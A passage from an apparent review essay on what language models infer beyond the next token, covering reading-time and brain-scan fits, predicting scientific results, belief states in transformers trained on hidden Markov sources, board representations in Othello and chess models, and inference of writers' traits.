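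### Reading times and brain scans

Guessing tokens on a website is an unnatural task, and people's brains might predict language better than people can report. People read predictable words faster, so reading times offer a less direct measure of prediction. The corresponding quantity for a model is surprisal, −log *q*(word|preceding text), which is the word's contribution to the prediction loss. Psycholinguists test how much surprisal improves a statistical fit to reading times that already accounts for each word's length and frequency.

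At first, models that predicted text better were also better at predicting how long people take to read each word. From around 2022, studies found that stronger models were worse at predicting reading times. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) argues that words are now far more predictable to models than to readers. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a strong model predicts "Tupelo", while many readers have never learned the fact or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. A model can also recall the exact word used thousands of words earlier, which few readers can do.

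Several findings are consistent with this explanation. The mismatch is especially clear for proper names and grows with model size, and limiting a model's access to earlier words often improves the fit. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) found that the trend persists when researchers remove the test passages from the training data, so leaked passages don't explain it. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from larger models when readers had to connect a verb to a distant subject, and the largest models fitted slightly worse.

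The same trend appears in functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in the brain. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2025) tested 17 models on brain scans of people listening to stories or reading short passages. Larger models fit both datasets worse, although on the smaller one the trend was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged over participants.

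*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers a competing explanation. In eye-tracking data from 470 people, reading times correlated best with a word's overall frequency and with its probability given only the word before it, and less well with probabilities based on longer contexts. Earlier work found that one family of models fit reading times best after about 2 billion tokens of training, which is around when their predictions most resemble these short-range statistics. Michaelov and Levy suggest that a reader's eyes must start moving on before the brain finishes integrating the sentence. If they are right, reading times underestimate what people could predict with more time, and a poor fit to reading times is weaker evidence that a model has passed human ability.

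Reading difficulty may also involve more than prediction. The sentence "The girl fed the lamb was upset" first suggests that the girl is feeding the lamb, until the word "was" rules this out. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) reports that people take over 300 milliseconds longer on "was" and the next two words than in an unambiguous version. GPT-2's surprisal rises by only about 4 bits. Reading usually slows by about 2 milliseconds per bit, so this predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds. Models might be less surprised because they consider several readings of a sentence at once, so the researchers tested models in which they could limit the number of readings. Allowing fewer readings increased the predicted delay, but it remained far too small. People may have to go back and reanalyse the sentence, which surprisal doesn't measure.

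The reversal in fit also depends on which layer of the model the predictions come from. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) took activations from inner layers of 21 models and applied the model's last step to them directly, which gives the next-word probabilities the model would have output had it stopped there. With these probabilities, larger models fitted human data as well as smaller ones or better. On one set of self-paced reading times, probabilities from layers between a fifth and two fifths of the way through improved the fit more than three times as much as those from the last fifth. But later layers did better when people had to choose between two possible next words, a slower task. Large models thus seem to form more human-like predictions partway through and then improve on them. Their final output is therefore weaker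 evidence that they process language differently from people, though similar probabilities don't prove a similar process.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Much of a model's advantage on web text comes from phrases, names and repetition. Predicting news stories and scientific papers takes more than this, because nobody knew the outcomes in advance. Models had not passed the best people at predicting news by the middle of 2026. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May the leading general-purpose models were approaching the combined forecast of the users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, but were still well behind its professional forecasters. These models were post-trained and were answering explicit questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a base model's probabilities contain.

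*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts. Neuroscientists took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different result, for instance by swapping the roles of two brain regions. They left the background and methods unchanged and kept the text coherent. A model was correct if its perplexity, which is lower for text it assigns higher probability, was lower on the real abstract than on the altered one. The 15 models averaged 81.4%. The 171 human experts, who chose between the two versions, averaged 63.4%. Accuracy was 66.2% for answers from those who rated their expertise on an item highest.

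The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences with the altered result, so they were using the background and methods, not just detecting awkward wording. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the scores either. Luo and colleagues found no sign of it in a standard test, and a small model they trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test items and all preprints, also beat the experts.

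Sampling would hardly have revealed this knowledge. Suppose two versions of an abstract have 250 tokens each, with perplexities of 10.0 and 10.1. The first is then (10.1/10.0)²⁵⁰, or about 12, times as probable as the second. But its probability is only 10⁻²⁵⁰, so the model would never write either version. Asked to complete the abstract, it would write some result in its own words. If it gave "increases" a probability of 60% and "decreases" 40%, it would report a decrease in 40% of samples, and no single sample would show which result it gave the higher probability. Comparing two fixed versions reveals that preference, but somebody first had to supply the right answer as a candidate, as with the maker of the Volvo bus.

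It is less clear what the models have learned here. Authors write the background of an abstract after seeing their results, so the opening may hint at the outcome. A model can use those hints to predict the text, but they would not be available to anyone forecasting the experiment before it took place. The experts saw the same hints but may have been worse at using them. A model could also do well by having learned what neuroscientists expect, provided that most published results agree with expectations. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) found that models give higher perplexity to papers that scientists consider surprising. Those papers report real findings too, so in such cases low perplexity reflects what the field expects rather than what is true.

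A model's skill also need not resemble an expert's. The difficulty of test items for models correlated only weakly with their difficulty for people (0.15), compared with 0.75 between one model and another. In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on the test.

Models do much less well when they have to state their predictions. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) described 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology and asked 15 models to predict the outcomes as multiple-choice answers, numbers or free text. The models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence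 they stated. In Luo and colleagues' test, by contrast, models were more likely to be right when the difference in perplexity was larger.

We would expect this contrast if models' probabilities reflected knowledge about experiments that their written answers leave out. Luo and colleagues also found that base models outperformed their own chat versions, and they suspect that training for conversation does some damage. But the two tests differ in too many other ways to establish that models have this unexpressed knowledge. Choosing between two finished abstracts is far easier than producing a number, and Sehwag and colleagues gave the models descriptions written by annotators instead of the authors' own framing. Measuring how much knowledge goes unexpressed would require testing the same models on the same experiments in both ways.

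## What an optimal predictor must keep track of beyond the next token

Nobody can say exactly what an optimal predictor of ordinary text would have to know, so it is hard to check whether a model knows it. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model on text from an artificial source whose hidden workings they chose. They calculate what an optimal predictor would infer after every token, then look for the result in the model's activations.

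### Hidden Markov models and belief states

The usual source is a hidden Markov model, a machine with a set of states. At each step it outputs a token and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A reader sees the tokens but not the states. Each token *x* has a matrix *T*(*x*), whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a machine in state *i* outputs *x* and moves to state *j*.

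A predictor that has the matrices but can't see the state can keep a probability for each state. This list of probabilities, written as a row η, is its belief state. When the token *x* arrives, the belief state becomes

η′ = η*T*(*x*) / (η*T*(*x*)**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The product η*T*(*x*) gives, for each state, the probability that the machine output *x* and is now in that state. The denominator adds these up, which gives the probability of *x* itself. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1, so the update is an application of Bayes' rule.

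*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the zero-one-random process, which outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its states are S₀, S₁ and S_R, named for what the process outputs next. In that order, *T*(0) has the rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (½, 0, 0), and *T*(1) has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (½, 0, 0).

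Someone who starts reading at a random point has the belief state (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If the first token is 0, η*T*(0) is (1/6, ⅓, 0). Dividing by the sum of these numbers, ½, gives the new belief state (⅓, ⅔, 0). If the second token is 1, the product is (0, 0, ⅔) and the belief state becomes (0, 0, 1), so the reader knows that a random bit comes next. If the tokens are instead 1 and then 0, the same calculation gives (½, ½, 0), because either bit could be the random one.

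| Text so far | Belief state (S₀, S₁, S_R) | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | ½ | ½ |
| 10 | (½, ½, 0) | ½ | ¼ |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | ½ | 1 |

The optimal next-token prediction is the same in all three cases, but the belief states differ, and so do the predictions for the token after next. After "01", the machine outputs a random bit and then always a 0. After "10", it is equally likely to output 0 then 1, or 1 then a random bit, so the second token is 0 with probability ¼.

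A predictor that kept only its current output, a probability of ½ for each token, would lose this difference and soon make worse predictions. Suppose the next token is 0. The token after it is then certain to be 0 if the text was "01" and 1 if the text was "10", but this predictor couldn't distinguish the two cases. Since one token in three is random, an optimal predictor has an average loss of ⅓ bit per token on this source, while one that always gives each token a probability of ½ has a loss of 1 bit.

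The experts and non-experts in the earlier example are also hidden states, but ones that never change. Experts give the right answer 90% of the time and writers overall give it 30% of the time, so one right answer raises the probability that the writer is an expert from 25% to 0.25 × 0.9/0.3 = 75%. The next token may be "The" whoever is writing, but the updated probability changes the prediction of the writer's next answer. Shai and colleagues propose treating the different users in a model's training data in the same way.

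### When the next token requires the whole future

Some predictors can give correct probabilities for each next token only if they keep track of everything the past reveals about the entire future. *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States* (Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi, 2026) proves this for predictors that carry a state from one token to the next. The proof assumes that the state always gives the correct probabilities for the next token, and that the next state depends only on the current state and the token that arrives.

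The reason is that the predictor can be run forward. Its state gives the probabilities of the next token, each possible token leads to a definite new state, and that state gives the probabilities of the token after it. The probability of any continuation of *L* tokens is therefore

*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*_L | past) = *q*(*x*₁|*s*₀) *q*(*x*₂|*s*₁) ⋯ *q*(*x*_L|*s*_{L−1}),

where *s*₀ is the current state, and *s*₀ and the continuation together determine all the later states.

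Recurrent neural networks read one token at a time and carry forward a state of fixed size, so they cannot recover anything they drop. Feng and Meng (2026) state formally in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* that if two histories lead to the same state, they still share a state whenever the same tokens follow both. Their example is counting the ones among the last *n* bits. Storing the count takes only about log₂ *n* bits of memory, but updating it also requires knowing which bit is about to leave the window. For one source they analyse, tracking the count to a fixed accuracy takes memory proportional to *n*. A predictor can therefore need much more memory than it takes to store its current answer.

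Transformers are not recurrent in this sense, because attention gives them access to all earlier tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether they need belief states.

### How much of the state the text reveals

Computational mechanics, a branch of the physics of complex systems, can measure how much of a predictor's memory shows in the text. It groups all pasts that lead to the same probabilities for the whole future, and calls each group a causal state. The entropy of the causal state, called the statistical complexity, is the information the process stores. The excess entropy is the information that the past and the future share. *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (Mahoney, Ellison and colleagues, 2011) explains that the stored information can exceed the shared information. The difference, called the crypticity, measures how uncertain the current state remains for someone who reads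 everything that comes afterwards but nothing before.

Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield (2009), in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes*, calculated how much information an optimal predictor must store for two simple sources of zeros and ones. The Golden Mean process never outputs two zeros in a row, and after a 1 it outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its causal state is just the last token. The Even process outputs ones only in blocks of even length, and its causal state is whether the current block is complete or still needs another 1. Each process is in one state two thirds of the time and in the other one third, so the predictor must store 0.918 bits for either source.

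| | Stored | Shared by past and future | Crypticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even process | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits | 0 |
| Golden Mean process | 0.918 bits | 0.252 bits | 0.667 bits |

In the Even process, a reader can recover the state by counting the ones before the next 0, since an odd number means a block was unfinished. In the Golden Mean process, a 0 means the previous token was a 1, but a 1 could have followed either token. The process is in the same state after that 1 in both cases, so later tokens can't distinguish them. A 1 occurs two thirds of the time and leaves one bit of uncertainty each time, which gives the 0.667 bits.

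An optimal predictor of the Golden Mean process that generates text by sampling needs 0.918 bits of memory, but its later text, however long, reveals at most 0.252 bits of that information. Anyone who can see its next-symbol probabilities can still tell its states apart, because it gives a 0 a probability of ½ in one state and zero in the other. In the zero-one-random process, by contrast, different belief states can have the same next-symbol probabilities.

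High crypticity doesn't mean that the hidden information improves prediction much. If a coin lands on the same side as last time in 51% of tosses, an optimal predictor has to store the last side, which is one bit, but past and future tosses share only about 0.0003 bits. This comes close to the extreme that *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) calls "truly cryptic", where past and future share none of the stored information. A predictor that didn't store the last side and always gave heads a probability of ½ would have a loss only about 0.0003 bits per toss above the minimum.

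### Finding belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models and looked for the belief states inside them. The transformers had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The first hidden Markov model, Mess3, has a hidden state for each of the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then outputs the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

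A belief state for Mess3 consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each letter moves the belief to a new point, and each of the three possible moves squeezes the triangle into a smaller region. Repeating the moves in every order produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. During training, the model receives only the letters and no information about the states or the triangle.

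The researchers recorded the activations after every possible input and used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in the last layer's residual stream to the three probabilities. The resulting points closely reproduced the fractal. A regression on 64 numbers might produce this shape by accident, so they fitted it on 20% of the data and found similar errors on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. They also applied the method at earlier stages of training and found that the fractal emerged gradually as the prediction loss fell.

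This is good evidence that the model had learned to update its predictions almost optimally. But in Mess3 each belief state gives a different set of probabilities for the next letter, so anyone who knows the source could calculate the belief state from the model's output. The result therefore doesn't show that the model holds more information than its output contains.

The second source, RRXOR, was designed to separate belief states from next-token probabilities. It outputs bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Given where a group begins, an optimal predictor assigns even odds to the second bit whatever the first one was, but it needs the first one to predict the third. A predictor that starts at a random point also has to infer where the groups begin. This results in 36 belief states, many with the same next-token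 probabilities.

Shai and colleagues again fitted a regression, then measured the distance between every pair of belief states as the model represented them. The distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in the measured distances (R² = 0.95), while the distances between the next-token probabilities explained only 31%. The model therefore distinguished contexts that have the same next-token probabilities. However, the regression had picked out the directions that best fit the belief states, so the comparison shows that this information is easy to read from the activations, but not that it accounts for most of what they contain.

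The regression recovered this pattern only when it used the activations of all the layers together. No single layer contained it, and the last one represented it poorly. That makes sense, because the last layer at each position is used only to predict the next token. When two belief states lead to the same next-token prediction, keeping them distinct in that layer doesn't improve the prediction. Later positions can still read the difference from earlier layers through attention. A researcher who probes only the last layer may therefore miss information that the model has computed.

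These experiments used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three different tokens. They didn't test whether the model uses the belief states in its later predictions. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) has since found belief states in a model trained on more realistic text.

### How a transformer computes and stores a belief

The exact update is hard for a transformer to carry out, because each belief depends on the one before it, while an attention layer processes all positions at once. Each position can only add up contributions from the tokens before it. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, propose that attention therefore computes something close to

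*P*(*S*) + Σ [*P*(*S*|*x*ₛ) − *P*(*S*)],

where *S* is the current hidden state and the sum runs over the tokens *x*ₛ so far. Each token makes the correction that would be right if it were the only evidence.

Adding up a separate correction for each token can give an impossible probability. Suppose a Mess3 sequence begins with AA. The probability of state A starts at 0.33. The second A alone would raise it by 0.52, to 0.85. The first A alone would raise it by only 0.44, to 0.77, because the machine may have changed state since then. Adding both corrections gives 0.33 + 0.52 + 0.44 = 1.29, while the exact update gives 0.97.

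Piotrowski and colleagues found both stages in single-layer transformers. After attention, the activations formed a fractal with a different shape from the true one, as their theory had predicted. The small neural network after attention then changed this into nearly the correct shape. The attention weights hardly depended on the letters and fell exponentially with distance, at the same rate that old evidence loses its value in Mess3. So the model computed approximately the right belief in a way that fits its architecture, without updating it step by step.

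Twenty yes-or-no properties of a document, such as whether the writer is an expert, can combine in about a million ways. A belief state that stores a probability for each combination needs about a million numbers, but current models have only thousands in their residual stream. Twenty probabilities are enough if learning some of the properties never changes the probabilities of the others.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether models take this shortcut. They ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data indicated that the tokens had parts. A joint belief over all five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations,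 and each process had its own directions, nearly perpendicular to those of the others. Larger models gave similar results, even though their residual streams had 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint belief.

Models seem biased toward keeping a separate belief about each process, even when this makes their predictions worse. The researchers replaced some of the tokens with random ones, so a reader could no longer be sure which tokens were informative. Beliefs about the five processes then become correlated, and separate beliefs can't capture the correlation. The models' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, then gained more only gradually.

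In these experiments, as with Mess3, each process's belief can be worked out from its next-token probabilities. The experiments are therefore evidence about how models organise what they infer, not about how much they hold beyond their output. They do answer the objection that large models would have no room for belief states. But if language models work the same way, they may lose track of how their beliefs about a writer depend on one another.

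### Whether good prediction requires a belief state

An optimal predictor doesn't have to contain a belief state. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that any probability distribution over sequences can be written as a collection of next-token distributions, one for each possible context. A table of these distributions would predict perfectly by looking up the text so far. For the zero-one-random process, the rows for "10" and "01" would have the same entry, and neither would contain anything about the token after next. One could calculate those later probabilities using other rows, but looking up the next-token distribution doesn't include that calculation.

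Nobody could build such a table for ordinary language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, contexts of just ten tokens would need about 10⁴⁷ rows, and almost none of them would occur in the training data. A language model therefore has to treat many different contexts alike, and grouping them by what they imply about the future is an efficient way to do that. This is a reason to expect something like belief states, but it doesn't prove that they exist. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly, even though its belief states can't be read out with a linear map.

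Limited capacity also doesn't explain why their own model learned belief states for RRXOR. There are only about 2,000 contexts of up to ten bits, and the model had roughly 140,000 weights, so it probably had room for a lookup table. The experiment shows that ordinary training tended towards belief states even when the model had an alternative.

A transformer can also avoid storing a belief by recomputing what it needs. To predict the third bit in RRXOR, it can use attention to look up the first two. The recurrent theorem doesn't rule this out, because the text always contains all the information the past provides about the future. Feng and Meng count a stored record of past tokens as part of a predictor's state, so by their definition a transformer that keeps the whole text meets the theorem's requirement without inferring anything.

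*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a model can predict every next token perfectly even if the final activations from which it computes its output lack the information needed to predict the rest of the text. Training a model to predict each of the next several tokens still doesn't guarantee that these activations contain that information.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained transformers on random drives through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. An ordinary transformer's most probable next turn was always legal. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model continued them identically in only 65% of cases. An ideal belief state would be the same for both, because how the taxi reached the intersection doesn't affect where it can go next. When the researchers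 forced random detours, 85% of the model's routes were valid, compared with 97% without detours.

They also trained a version that had to predict its own next activations from its current ones and the next token, which encourages it to carry a state forward as a recurrent network does. Its activations used about 53 effective dimensions instead of 160, and 95% of its routes still worked after the detours. Even so, it gave matching routes the same continuations only 71% of the time. Both models kept distinctions that an optimal predictor would have dropped, rather than simply losing track of the city. This suggests that training on next tokens leads to a less tidy internal state than the theory describes.

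### Whether models prepare for later tokens

The best reason to expect a transformer to compute more than its next output is that later positions can reuse the result. A model has a fixed number of layers for each token, and a complicated inference may take most of them. If the model makes that inference at an earlier position and leaves the result in the residual stream, attention can retrieve it at later positions, where the remaining layers can build on it. Training can favour this because the loss on a later token also changes the weights that produced the earlier activations.

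In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways a model's computation at one token might help it predict later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes things that are useless for the current token because they will help later. With breadcrumbs, it computes only what helps with the current token, and this happens to be useful later too. To measure the difference, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss on later tokens could not affect how the model computed earlier activations. This training doesn't reward pre-caching, but breadcrumbs can still occur.

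The first experiment used a task in which calculating values in advance helps. The model received a random number *x* at each position and usually had to repeat it, but sometimes had to give the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating the sine of each number as it arrives doesn't help at that position, but calculating all ten at once later is hard for a network with two layers. The ordinary model learned to calculate the sines in advance, and a linear probe could read them from its first layer. The model did this even when only 1% of positions required the sum, so that about 90% of the sines were never needed. Its error was then 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

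On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28, and a myopic version reached 3.40. A model that saw only the current token reached 5.33, so the myopic model gained 94% of the benefit of context. At this size, nearly everything a model left for later positions also helped predict the next token. This counts against the idea that any good predictor must hold much information beyond what its current output requires. However, the training passages were only 64 tokens long, which left little opportunity to prepare for distant text.

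The difference between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Current models are far larger, so they may prepare for later tokens much more. This preparation also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models' early computations contained information mostly about the next few tokens when they generated text from an artificial grammar, but also a good deal about much later steps when they had to find a long path through a graph.

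Training doesn't always find such a solution, even when it would lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan gave models a star-shaped graph with several arms and asked for the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. Only the first step is hard, because after it the model just follows the arm. The model can find that step by tracing the path backwards from the goal. During training, however, the model is given the correct path up to each step, so it quickly learns to follow arms and gets little help in learning to choose one. The trained models picked an arm at random. A transformer trained with an additional objective from Teoh and colleagues solved nearly all such graphs, so the ordinary models failed because of their training, not because the network couldn't look ahead.

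## What trained models have been found to represent about the writer and the world

Researchers have tried to get closer to ordinary language than artificial sources allow by planting a hidden variable in otherwise normal text, and by studying texts such as game records, whose hidden facts they can look up. They found that some models estimate how skilled a writer is, and that others predict text almost perfectly without a coherent representation of what it describes.

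### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* used Gemma 2 2B, a small base model from Google, to write 400,000 passages of 256 tokens each. At every token, the researcher added one of eight fixed vectors to Gemma's activations, which made some words slightly more likely. The vector in use was the hidden variable. The eight vectors were arranged in a ring. At each token, the current vector stayed with probability 0.95 and was otherwise replaced by one of its two neighbours, so each vector lasted about 20 tokens on average. The researcher then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the passages alone.

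An ideal observer of these passages knows the rules of the ring and each token's probability under each vector, so it can update its belief state by Bayes' rule. Even this observer identifies the current vector correctly only 76% of the time. A token provides 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence, or 1.4 to 2.9 bits over 20 tokens, and identifying one of eight equally likely vectors takes 3 bits.

A linear probe on the new model's activations accounted for about half of the variation in the ideal observer's belief (R² = 0.49). The probe's top prediction was the right vector 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

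Some of this could come from features of ordinary text, so the researcher trained two more models for comparison. One was trained only on text that Gemma wrote without the added vectors. It predicted the vector somewhat better than chance, but a probe on its activations fitted the ideal belief poorly. The other was trained on text with the same eight vectors, each again lasting about 20 tokens, but any vector could be followed by any of the other seven. This model reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring passages.

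Tracking the current vector also helps this second model make predictions, so its high score isn't evidence against belief states, but it does limit what we can conclude from the ring model's score. Most of the fit comes from identifying the active vector, and only about 0.08 comes from information about which vectors follow which. The researcher checked this by comparing the two models on only the part of each passage before the first change, where the order of the ring can't help, and found that they did equally well.

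The ring model also seems to have learned the order itself. The researcher averaged its activations for each vector, again using only text before the first change, and looked for a plane in which the eight averages lay on a circle. The true order fitted best out of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle. The true order did not stand out in either comparison model. However, the circle explained only 38% of the variation among the averages. All of this evidence also comes from reading activations, and the researcher did not test whether changing these activations changes the model's predictions.

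### A search in an existing model

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief states in Gemma 2 9B without knowing in advance what they would be about. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call these vectors features, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as dates or quoted speech. Levinson took 16,384 features from one layer, grouped those that pointed in related directions, and kept 13 groups whose combined activity seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron, the shapes that probabilities over three or four hidden states would form.

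Several features can fill a triangle without representing any mixture of states, if each one simply covers its own region. Levinson therefore tested whether a position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. It did for five of the 13 groups: three passed near the corners and four in the interior, including two that passed in both. For comparison, Levinson also divided the features into groups at random. Three random groups had a suitable shape, and none of them passed. (One caption in the paper mentions a random group that passed in the interior, but the figures below it show no such group.)

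Three random groups are too few for a strong comparison. If random groups were as likely to pass as the others, and five of the 16 groups passed, all three random groups would still fail 29% of the time. A position in the triangle also combines information from several features, so it may predict better than one feature for that reason alone. Levinson raises this possibility for the group with the clearest result.

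Only one of the five groups had corners that could be described well enough for an intervention. They corresponded roughly to writing in the third, first and second person. When Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner, the model's text matched it 42% of the time at the best setting, but the same procedure scored up to 36% on a random group. The grammatical-person group had also failed in the interior, where a belief spread over several states should matter most, and grammatical person is usually visible in the words themselves. The search is therefore only weak evidence of belief states in a real language model.

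### The board behind a list of moves

Game records allow firmer tests, because the moves determine the position on the board but the record doesn't include it. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. A small neural network used as a probe could recover the contents of the board from the model's activations, although linear probes did badly.

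That left some doubt about whether the model or the probe had worked out the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed it. The model represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. A disc that stays black alternates between "mine" and "yours" with each move, so a linear probe for "black" fails, while linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" work. Both studies also found that editing the board represented in the activations could change the model's moves to match, so the model uses this representation. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report very similar board features in seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral.

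Othello-GPT had learned from random legal moves. The same methods worked poorly on a model trained on about 130,000 games between people, so it was unclear whether models form such representations only from artificial data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that 130,000 games were too few, and trained models on 16 million human chess games. The models read and predicted records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time.

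The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so it was not copying games it had seen. Linear probes identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% on a network with random weights. The 75% is high partly because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty.

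Karvonen then tested whether the model relies on this board. He found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the activations, without changing the text. After this edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece. Without the edit, 41% were legal on that board, and the illegal moves usually involved moving the missing piece.

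### How good the players are

The chess records contained only moves, but Karvonen knew the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. After 25 to 35 turns, a linear probe on the model's activations could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The accuracy was 69% on a network with random weights, so part of the difference can be detected with little processing of the moves. Estimating a player's exact rating was harder because most of the players had similar ratings. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the random network.

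To change the model's estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model played against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program. The table gives the larger model's score, counting a draw as half a win.

| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
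|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The second row matters most here. Twenty random moves look like very weak play, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Karvonen suggests that the model then predicts weak players' moves. Adding the vector multiplied the model's score by 2.6, so it could play much better in these positions than it had been.

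The Codex experiment with buggy prompts suggested the same thing from outputs alone. The chess work adds a probe for the model's estimate of skill and an intervention that changes its play. The drop after subtracting the vector is weak evidence, because many kinds of interference would make a model play worse. Few would make it play better, so the improvement after adding the vector is stronger evidence. Still, positions after random moves are unfamiliar as well as badly played, and the vector may also help the model handle unfamiliar positions. In normal games, adding it helped very little. Karvonen's explanation is that the average player in the training games had a rating of 1,690, above the model's own level, so an expectation of weak play was not holding the model back.

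### Traits of people who write prose

Prose contains clues about its writer too. In one example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), someone complained about waiting at a junction to make a hook turn, and GPT-4 concluded that they lived in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common.

The researchers collected comments from 520 Reddit users and labelled the writers' traits by hand, using search engines for the difficult cases. They then asked nine models to infer each trait from the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels the researchers were reasonably sure of, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%.

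| Trait | GPT-4's first guess agreed with the label |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

Larger models did better, with the smallest Llama 2 model reaching 51% and the largest 66%. Some traits were easy to identify because the writer had stated them outright, so the researchers also ran the comments through commercial software that removes places, names, dates and numbers. GPT-4 still identified the location correctly about 55% of the time, often from regional expressions and other indirect clues. Memorisation of the comments seems unlikely to explain these results, since a check found that the models could repeat only a few common links and quotations.

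All of this evidence comes from the outputs of assistants that the researchers had told to work out who the writer was. It shows that these models can infer a writer's traits, but not that they do so whenever they predict text. Because the labels were people's judgements, agreement with them also can't show that a model infers more than a careful reader would. However, GPT-4 did find many traits that the labellers could identify only from the name of the forum, which the models never saw.

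### Facts that no training document states

A model can also combine clues from many separate documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between a place labelled only with a code, such as "City 50337", and real cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No training document contained more than one such measurement or the place's real name. One distance narrows the place to a circle on the globe, and a few circles from different cities cross at a single point.

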